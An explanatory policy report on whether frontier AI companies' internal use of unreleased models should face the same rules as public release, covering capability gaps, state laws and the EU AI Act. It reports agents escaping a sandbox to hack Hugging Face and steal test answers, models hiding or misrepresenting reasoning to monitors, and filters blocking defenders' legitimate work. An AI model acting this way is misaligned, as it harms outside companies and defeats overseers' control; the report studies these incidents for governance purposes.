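# Should frontier AI developers face the same restrictions on internal use of their models as on public release?

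## What counts as internal use, and what would "the same restrictions" mean?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, built by a handful of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before customers can use a new one, the company's own staff usually use it to write software, prepare training data and run experiments. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this internal use starts weeks or months before release in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Yet rules for frontier models focus mainly on systems that outsiders can use, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. One remedy is equal restrictions, under which internal use would have to meet the restrictions that apply to public release. How much that would demand of developers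 depends on where internal use begins and on what "the same" means.

### The vocabulary

A model is "frontier" only until better ones arrive. Under Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a model can count as frontier if it has at least some of four features: a significant advance on the state of the art, a breakthrough in size or computing power, an unusual capacity to learn by itself, and the ability to act directly in the world. Models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code execution are called agents. When asked about a bug, a chatbot suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

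During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). A checkpoint can already do useful work, so staff may be using an early one while training continues.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Filters, many of them programs called classifiers, scan the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring means searching usage records for problems, and access limits determine who can use the model. Developers also keep a version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", that complies with nearly any request. Testers need it because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of virology if it refuses to discuss viruses. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use such versions for research and development too.

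### One model's path to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, went through most of the stages between training and public release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model and its safety tests, the company first trained the model on material from the public internet, other datasets and text generated by earlier models. It then trained the model further to make it an assistant with the character the company wanted.

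Until then, Anthropic had let its staff use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The new model's abilities worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a model back from its internal agent tools for 24 hours. Only a small group had access during that time, while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests. The team replayed a week of real requests to the company's coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. The team looked for misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

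Internal use began on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used the model for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with frequent human involvement and sometimes without it. Anthropic was still developing the model and changed its training several times in response to how early checkpoints behaved. The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only during internal use.

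Anthropic had used the model internally for 42 days when it announced a limited release, which gives a model only to selected outside organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extends access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive security work. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to offer such a model to everyone.

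A week later, Anthropic publicly released a different model, Claude Fable 5, which it introduced as a model of the Mythos class "made safe for general use". Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the new Claude Mythos 5, which share a system card, as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic's chatbot passes to Opus 4.8 instead (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Mythos 5 lacks some of these blocks, so the two products differ in the safeguards around the model.

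Developers use some models internally without releasing them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's staff were heavily using one such model, known as Model 2, for coding, agent work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it.

### How internal use differs from release

Researchers often call internal use "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition but add that the system must already be performing tasks, which separates use from development. They find that internal use differs from release in configuration, access and applications, a scheme similar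 to Stix and colleagues' earlier one.

Configuration is how the company sets up the model. Inside the company, the model often runs with fewer safeguards and more permissions. It may be able to read the company's private code, edit experimental code or start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's servers.

Access concerns how people reach the model and how much of it they can change. Customers use a metered and logged interface. An employee with the right permissions may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. AI systems can also access one another, with one system deciding which others to call on and few people involved.

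Internal applications can carry higher stakes. Kwon and Casper's examples include analysing detailed data about users' behaviour and automating AI research. A model that automates AI research helps to build its successor, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If each successor is more capable and does the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

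Kwon and Casper describe what companies can do and often do, though outsiders have little means of counting how often. Anthropic's own documents support part of their description. Mythos Preview worked as an agent across much of the company, though Anthropic gave it no permission to manage access controls. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so evidently an employee could still do this. However, a developer knows who its employees are and controls the environment they work in, neither of which is true for public users.

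### Where the boundary is hard to draw

Internal use here means putting a model to work inside the company for purposes other than testing it. Testing needs a separate category because banning it would prevent safety checks, some of which require a version of the model without safeguards. In practice, though, use and testing overlap. Ordinary staff use of Mythos Preview exposed problems that the formal tests had missed. Models can also reach the outside world during training. Anthropic found that in about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and accessed the internet, before anyone had put it to use.

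A programmer at an AI company who uses the same coding assistant that customers buy is, for most purposes, another customer. If the assistant runs on an unreleased checkpoint, that is internal use, even if it looks identical. An intermediate case is when staff run a publicly sold model without its filters. A rule that covered only unreleased models would not cover this.

Agents that run experiments are even harder to classify. An agent that tests training methods for the next model is doing work the company relies on, but it is also part of that model's development. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could judge a system by what it does rather than what the company calls it, considering whether the organisation depends on its work and whether it reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would have trouble verifying this. A cap on the total computing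 power used to run a model before it meets the rules would be easier to check, but it might be a poor measure of the danger.

AI companies also pay outside workers, who are neither staff nor customers, to compare a model's answers and probe it for faults. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Which rules would apply to that gap depends on whether contractors count as insiders or as members of the public.

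The release date can also be unclear when a developer gives a model to selected partners first. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks if it releases a significantly more capable model. According to the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, the company gave its partners the model well before 7 April and so published the discussion too late. This complaint holds only if giving a model to a few partners counts as releasing it.

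### Four kinds of restriction

"Restrictions" is also a loose term, covering at least four kinds of rule. A company could accept one kind for internal use and refuse another.

| Kind of restriction | Example at release | Possible counterpart for internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on what the model will do | Blocks on cybersecurity questions in Fable 5 | Blocks for staff, or narrower permissions for agents |
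| Tests required before use | Safety evaluations before customers get access | A review such as the 24-hour window for Mythos Preview |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | A public system card | A risk report for each substantially more capable or riskier model in internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues recommend |
| Outside inspection | Trials by government bodies and other external testers | Inspectors with access to internal systems and records |

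Outside inspection differs most from what AI companies are used to. Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies' practice with that of other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must file their trial plans with the Food and Drug Administration before testing starts. Both regulators are involved well before a product reaches the market. An AI model in internal use gives regulators none of the evidence that follows a release, such as user complaints or independent studies, so they rely largely on what the company reports.

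### Three readings of "the same"

Later sections examine three readings of "the same": identical rules, an equal standard of risk, and equal timing. Each would apply differently to an Anthropic engineer who wants to find weak points in the company's own software by having the newest model attack it.

Under identical rules, internal use would require every safeguard, test and report that public release does. Kwon and Casper come close to this position when they argue that internal deployment of comparable systems should trigger "the same security and safety requirements" as external offerings. Taken literally, this would mean that the engineer gets an answer from Opus 4.8, just as a Fable 5 customer does. But "the same restrictions" is ambiguous, because outside users do not all face the same rules. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of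 access to its most capable models, with reduced blocks, and its own engineers could reasonably claim a place in one of them.

An equal standard of risk would set how much risk is acceptable and let developers choose how to meet it. The engineer could use the unblocked model if logging, isolated machines and a colleague's approval reduced the risk to the level that the public filters achieve. Someone would have to judge whether they did, and the methods for assessing risk are crude. Anthropic rates misalignment risk in words, and Axios reported that in August 2026 the company moved its rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also concedes that its assessments of what models can do rely increasingly on subjective judgement. An equal standard could also require stricter measures for internal use than for any public product, because an agent that can alter the code for training future models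 has a power that no customer's agent has.

An equal-timing rule would bar internal use of a model before its release but add no other restrictions. If limited release counts as release, Anthropic's staff would have waited less than 42 days longer for Mythos Preview, because partners had the model some weeks before the announcement. If only public release counts, staff would not have had it at all, because the public got Fable 5 instead, and Model 2 would also have gone unused. Testing would have to be exempt, so the rule's effect would depend on how much everyday work a developer could pass off as testing.

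A single law could also combine these readings. It might require identical incident reports for internal and external use, hold safeguards to an equal standard of risk, and let the developer decide the timing.

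## How far ahead are unreleased models, and what harm have they done?

Equal restrictions would change little if a company's unreleased models were barely better than the ones it sells, or if unreleased models had never harmed anyone. Evidence on both points emerged in 2026, mostly from the companies or from outside evaluators they gave access.

### The gap in points and in months

The best public figures on the gap come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was studying whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and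 reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, but they learned when most Anthropic employees could first use each one. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this date puts models the company never released on the same timeline as its products.

METR compared the models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, and it stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore built an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Because Anthropic adds its own benchmarks, its scores do not match Epoch's public ones, as the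 newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains.

A point on this index has no natural meaning, but two familiar models give a sense of scale. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy in February 2026, scored roughly 153. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic would give only to selected partners, scored roughly 161, about eight points higher.

METR's list includes three unreleased models from 2026, called Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 4, the newest, scored 178.6, about four points more than Opus 5.5 (174.5) and six more than Mythos 5.1 (172.5), according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

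The gap between internal and public models jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets one, so a single comparison depends heavily on the day chosen. In the November 2026 forum post *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton therefore used METR's chart to calculate the gap for every day from late February, when staff got an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. The average was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable.

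In one version of the analysis, Anthropic estimates that its index grew by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. Five points therefore equal almost four months of progress at the older pace and about two months at the newer one.

This figure covers one company over seven months and includes no data from OpenAI or Google. Brinton, who wants companies to use only released models for their research, also started counting on the day staff got access to a deliberately withheld model, so a longer window might give a smaller average. On the other hand, METR's dates leave out any time when the researchers building a model used it before most of their colleagues could.

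### Why a faster pace matters

When models improve faster, the same delay before release leaves outsiders further behind. Mythos Preview's limited release came 42 days after its internal use began. Progress over 42 days amounts to about 1.8 points at a rate of 15.5 points a year, and 3.3 points at a rate of 28.8.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

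The estimate is sensitive to how METR calculates it. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. The best models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how far it applies to messier work. Still, nearly all of METR's estimates point to some acceleration.

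METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI itself, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's data are consistent with this. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff that March, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even so, its researchers were building the next model with help from one that the public could not use.

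Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

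METR's visit revealed one telling difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a confidential version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. Using figures from it, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a regulator reading it would have thought the speedup was further below two than Anthropic's own staff did.

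### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw in popular software into a working attack. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI ran versions that were less likely to refuse, without the classifiers that block such activity in its public products. The tests took place in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept the agents away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems.

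The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI describes in its technical report of August 2026 as a "highly capable, internal-only research model". The internal model was responsible for much of what followed. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

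Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the agents reached several of the company's internal clusters and took credentials over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and tried to analyse the records with commercial frontier models. The safeguards on these released models, which the attacker was running without, blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they ran themselves.

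On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, acknowledged the unreleased model and confirmed that the safeguards had been off. The damage was wider than first reported. OpenAI found that the agents had also used other organisations' exposed credentials, and *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had breached a second company.

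The two companies' accounts leave some doubt about who noticed what. OpenAI's technical report has a section on how the company detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour. Yet according to Gioino, the same report showed that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Both can be true if someone at OpenAI noticed in another way, but the public heard of the attack from Hugging Face. There had also been warnings in May, when OpenAI's agents began to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July, when they caused an outage in an internal system.

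At first OpenAI treated the episode mainly as a security failure. It later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It called the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it had found from its models.

In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. Those models were also running without the monitoring and classifiers that the company uses on public versions. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

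### Would release rules have prevented it?

Of the rules on public release, the requirement for working safeguards would have had the best chance of stopping the intrusion. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. But it had switched them off for a test, and nearly any workable law on internal use would exempt testing.

A law might avoid this problem by exempting tests from any requirement to block dangerous behaviour, but not from monitoring, since developers can detect such behaviour without blocking it. A developer could let a model attempt anything inside the sandbox and still run monitors that raise an alarm when it tries to leave.

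Other release rules would have done less. Mandatory safety tests would not have prevented this accident, which happened during a safety test. A ban on using models before release would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, and it would also have to exempt testing. Disclosure rules mostly take effect after the damage. They might have helped here if OpenAI had been required to report the agents' odd behaviour in May, assuming somebody had recognised it as a problem. Outside inspectors with access to the records might also have spotted it.

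The incident was a failure of containment. A standard for sealing off test environments would have addressed it directly, but such a standard has no obvious counterpart at release, when the model is meant to reach the outside world. The incident is therefore strong evidence that unreleased models can hurt outsiders, but much weaker evidence for applying the current release rules to internal use.

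Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not say which ones.

### What staff say about unreleased models

Some people inside the companies think the problem is already worse than the published incidents suggest. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills cites more than two dozen sources, who said the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the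 people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently, and some want to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test results or internal documents to support their account. "Many employees" could be a tenth of the research staff or most of it. It is unclear which models failed which tests, or whether the failures were worse than those the companies have already disclosed. I think the story is good evidence of a dispute inside the companies but weak evidence about what the models can do.

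In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the worry exists. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work.

### Routes to harm before release

The idea that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the developer has it predates these incidents. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release suits products like cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the person who buys them. A frontier model can do damage before its release, in several ways.

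The best-documented harm is misconduct by the models themselves. It has happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has hurt companies that had nothing to do with the tests. But the known break-ins happened in tests with safeguards off, so they are weaker evidence of how often models misbehave in everyday internal work.

A misaligned model that writes training code or prepares training data might also pass its flaws to the next model, by accident or on purpose, and that model would then help to build another. This is still a forecast, though one precondition is already in place, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk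 Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Insiders might misuse a model, or someone might steal it, but none of the incidents described here involved either. The contractor conversations that ran without Anthropic's bioweapon filters show only that misuse was possible. OpenAI's agents got into the company's research infrastructure, but they were looking for the answers to a test.

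Finally, a company could build up capabilities that nobody outside can see and use them for commercial or political advantage before a government or competitor can respond. This harm is a forecast, but the delay that would make it possible, between staff using a model and outsiders learning what it can do, already exists. Most of Anthropic's staff could use Model 4 from late September, but its score became public on 5 November, in a report that Anthropic had invited and had the right to redact.

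## Which laws and company policies reach internal use today?

California law did not require Anthropic to tell the public about Model 4 while the model stayed in-house. Anthropic did have to give the state a confidential summary of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Lawyers disagree about how far the European Union's AI Act covers unreleased models. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval for a model before its staff can use it.

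### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. The law applies to a company once it starts training such a model, well before it has a product to sell.

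The public learns about a model only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party for use. By then the developer must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It counts only if the model caused it by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by evading control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

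Under this definition, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so contractors who rate a model's answers do not trigger a transparency report. The Project Glasswing partners probably do, although Anthropic could argue that they were mainly evaluating Mythos Preview in the weeks before it announced the project.

For internal use, the law's main requirement is that the developer write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but once the framework is public,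 the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

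Late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

That last change matters for a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report must state whether internal use was involved. But an AI agent can evidently break into another company without clearly triggering a report. Most categories of incident require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophe happened, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reported either.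 The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply, but the state would still have to show both the deception and the increased risk.

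The state can also learn of a problem from whistleblowers. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk and report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer who notices a model behaving strangely during ordinary work must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

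### New York and Illinois

The legislature's original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law and omits the prohibition.

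The current text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of deployment and its requirements for frameworks, and it also uses the phrase "extensively internally" without defining it. Its reporting rules are tighter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. As in California, summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months, but a developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to follow a different schedule. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, the act has no section on whistleblowers.

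New York also has a rule that applies before release. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a model used solely by staff in San Francisco might fall outside it. The office can consider further reporting requirements through regulation, which would let it ask for more detail about internal models without a new law.

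Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. Large developers will have to send regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

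Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also requires annual audits by independent third parties from 1 January 2028, while California and New York do not require them. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, gives the same start date for transparency reports and says that only the attorney general and the emergency management agency can enforce the law.

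The audits could be the most important part of the three state laws for internal use, because they would give someone outside the company a legal role in checking its claims. Their value will depend on whether auditors examine how staff and agents use unreleased models or only read the company's procedures.

All three laws could be short-lived. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's act is in tension with the Trump administration's push to replace differing state laws with a single federal one. SB 53 ceases to apply wherever federal law pre-empts it.

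### The EU AI Act

The European Union has much stronger penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 29 August its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had sent information requests to providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the first requests concerned systemic risk and followed that summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion.

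It is less clear whether the act covers a model that stays in-house. The act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are usable tools built around models. A coding agent with access to a company's files is a system, and the trained network inside it is a model. Duties for models, such as safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity, begin when a provider "places" the model on the EU market. Duties for systems can also begin when a provider "puts into service" a system in the EU, which the act defines to include supplying it for the provider's "own use". The dispute is over whether putting a system into service in-house also triggers the duties for the model inside it.

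Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the act usually applies to internal use. A frontier developer's staff and agents generally use a model through a system that provides tools and permissions. Under Recital 97 of the act, when the company puts that system into service for its own use, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. Recitals are explanatory statements at the start of an EU law that guide its interpretation but cannot override its articles. A US company could be covered if it made the system available to its staff in the EU, or even if those staff only used output from a system running in the United States. Apollo Research acknowledges that the question remains open.

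Huxiu instead sees a loophole in the act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duties for such models might therefore not have applied to the internal research model behind much of the Hugging Face intrusion. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, guidance from the law firm Weil, also says that the act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

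But Weil's answer is subject to two conditions in Recital 97. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the recital exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts a company's expense claims would probably qualify. Anthropic would have more trouble arguing that Claude is not essential to its products, because Claude writes most of the code it merges. The recital also provides that models with systemic risk, the category meant for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

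For frontier models, then, Apollo Research has the stronger argument, at least once staff rely on a model for everyday commercial work. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) likewise concludes that companies cannot assume unreleased models are out of scope.

The act's research exemptions complicate this. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads this narrowly, because the act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. Apollo's examples of exempt work include models built to study how neural networks function and a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. On this reading, an agent that helps train the next commercial model would not qualify. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before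 a model or system goes into service or onto the market. This exemption has no clear end point, so a company might describe months of useful work as development.

The Hugging Face intrusion began during testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also for Lawfare, concludes that the intrusion was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. The case for reportability was probably stronger because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available outside OpenAI. If the internal research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the testing exemption applied.

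Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how to meet the act's requirements. The act focuses on models placed on the market, but as Kwon and Casper explain, signatories must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must also run new evaluations when training or running the model takes enough additional computing power, or when the model gets new tools or permissions. But they must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get the company's general framework and any serious incident reports. The Code also lets each company define its own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, which could allow a company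 to treat internal use as safer than public release.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the US government deeper access than any of the state laws do. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. The programme would test for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims.

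Kwon and Casper find that the bill's enforcement is narrower than its requirements. It obliges all covered developers to take part, whether or not they release anything, but the ban that enforces this applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as releasing a model, or giving access to it, "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore refuse to take part and keep using a powerful model internally for years, and the department might not even know the model existed.

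The bill is separate from the legislation that Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026, which would restrict some internal use directly. The Trump administration also has a framework for AI models, which Conner (2026) describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

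### Why internal use slips through

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the federal bill and the EU rules, and found three recurring weaknesses: unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time, and regulators' lack of information.

Even the state laws, which explicitly mention internal use, are unclear about how much of it they cover. "Extensively" might refer to the number of staff using a model, the hours it runs or how much the company depends on it. Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview would meet almost any definition. A model that ten researchers use to write training code might not, although that code could affect every later product. Kwon and Casper attribute the difficulty to the assumption that a company develops a product before deploying it, which doesn't hold for models that help build their successors.

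An assessment covers a model at one point in time, but an internal model can change every day. Developers sell stable versions because a customer's software may break if a model changes without warning. Inside the company, staff can retrain a model, connect it to new tools and split it into variants at any time. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then adjusts it daily in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, none of them triggers a new disclosure. The EU's Code has the same weakness, because the company decides whether a change is "material".

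Three months is also a long time at the current pace of progress. The 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its limited release could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. At the faster of Anthropic's two estimated rates, its models gain about 7 points on the company's capability index in three months, which is nearly the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

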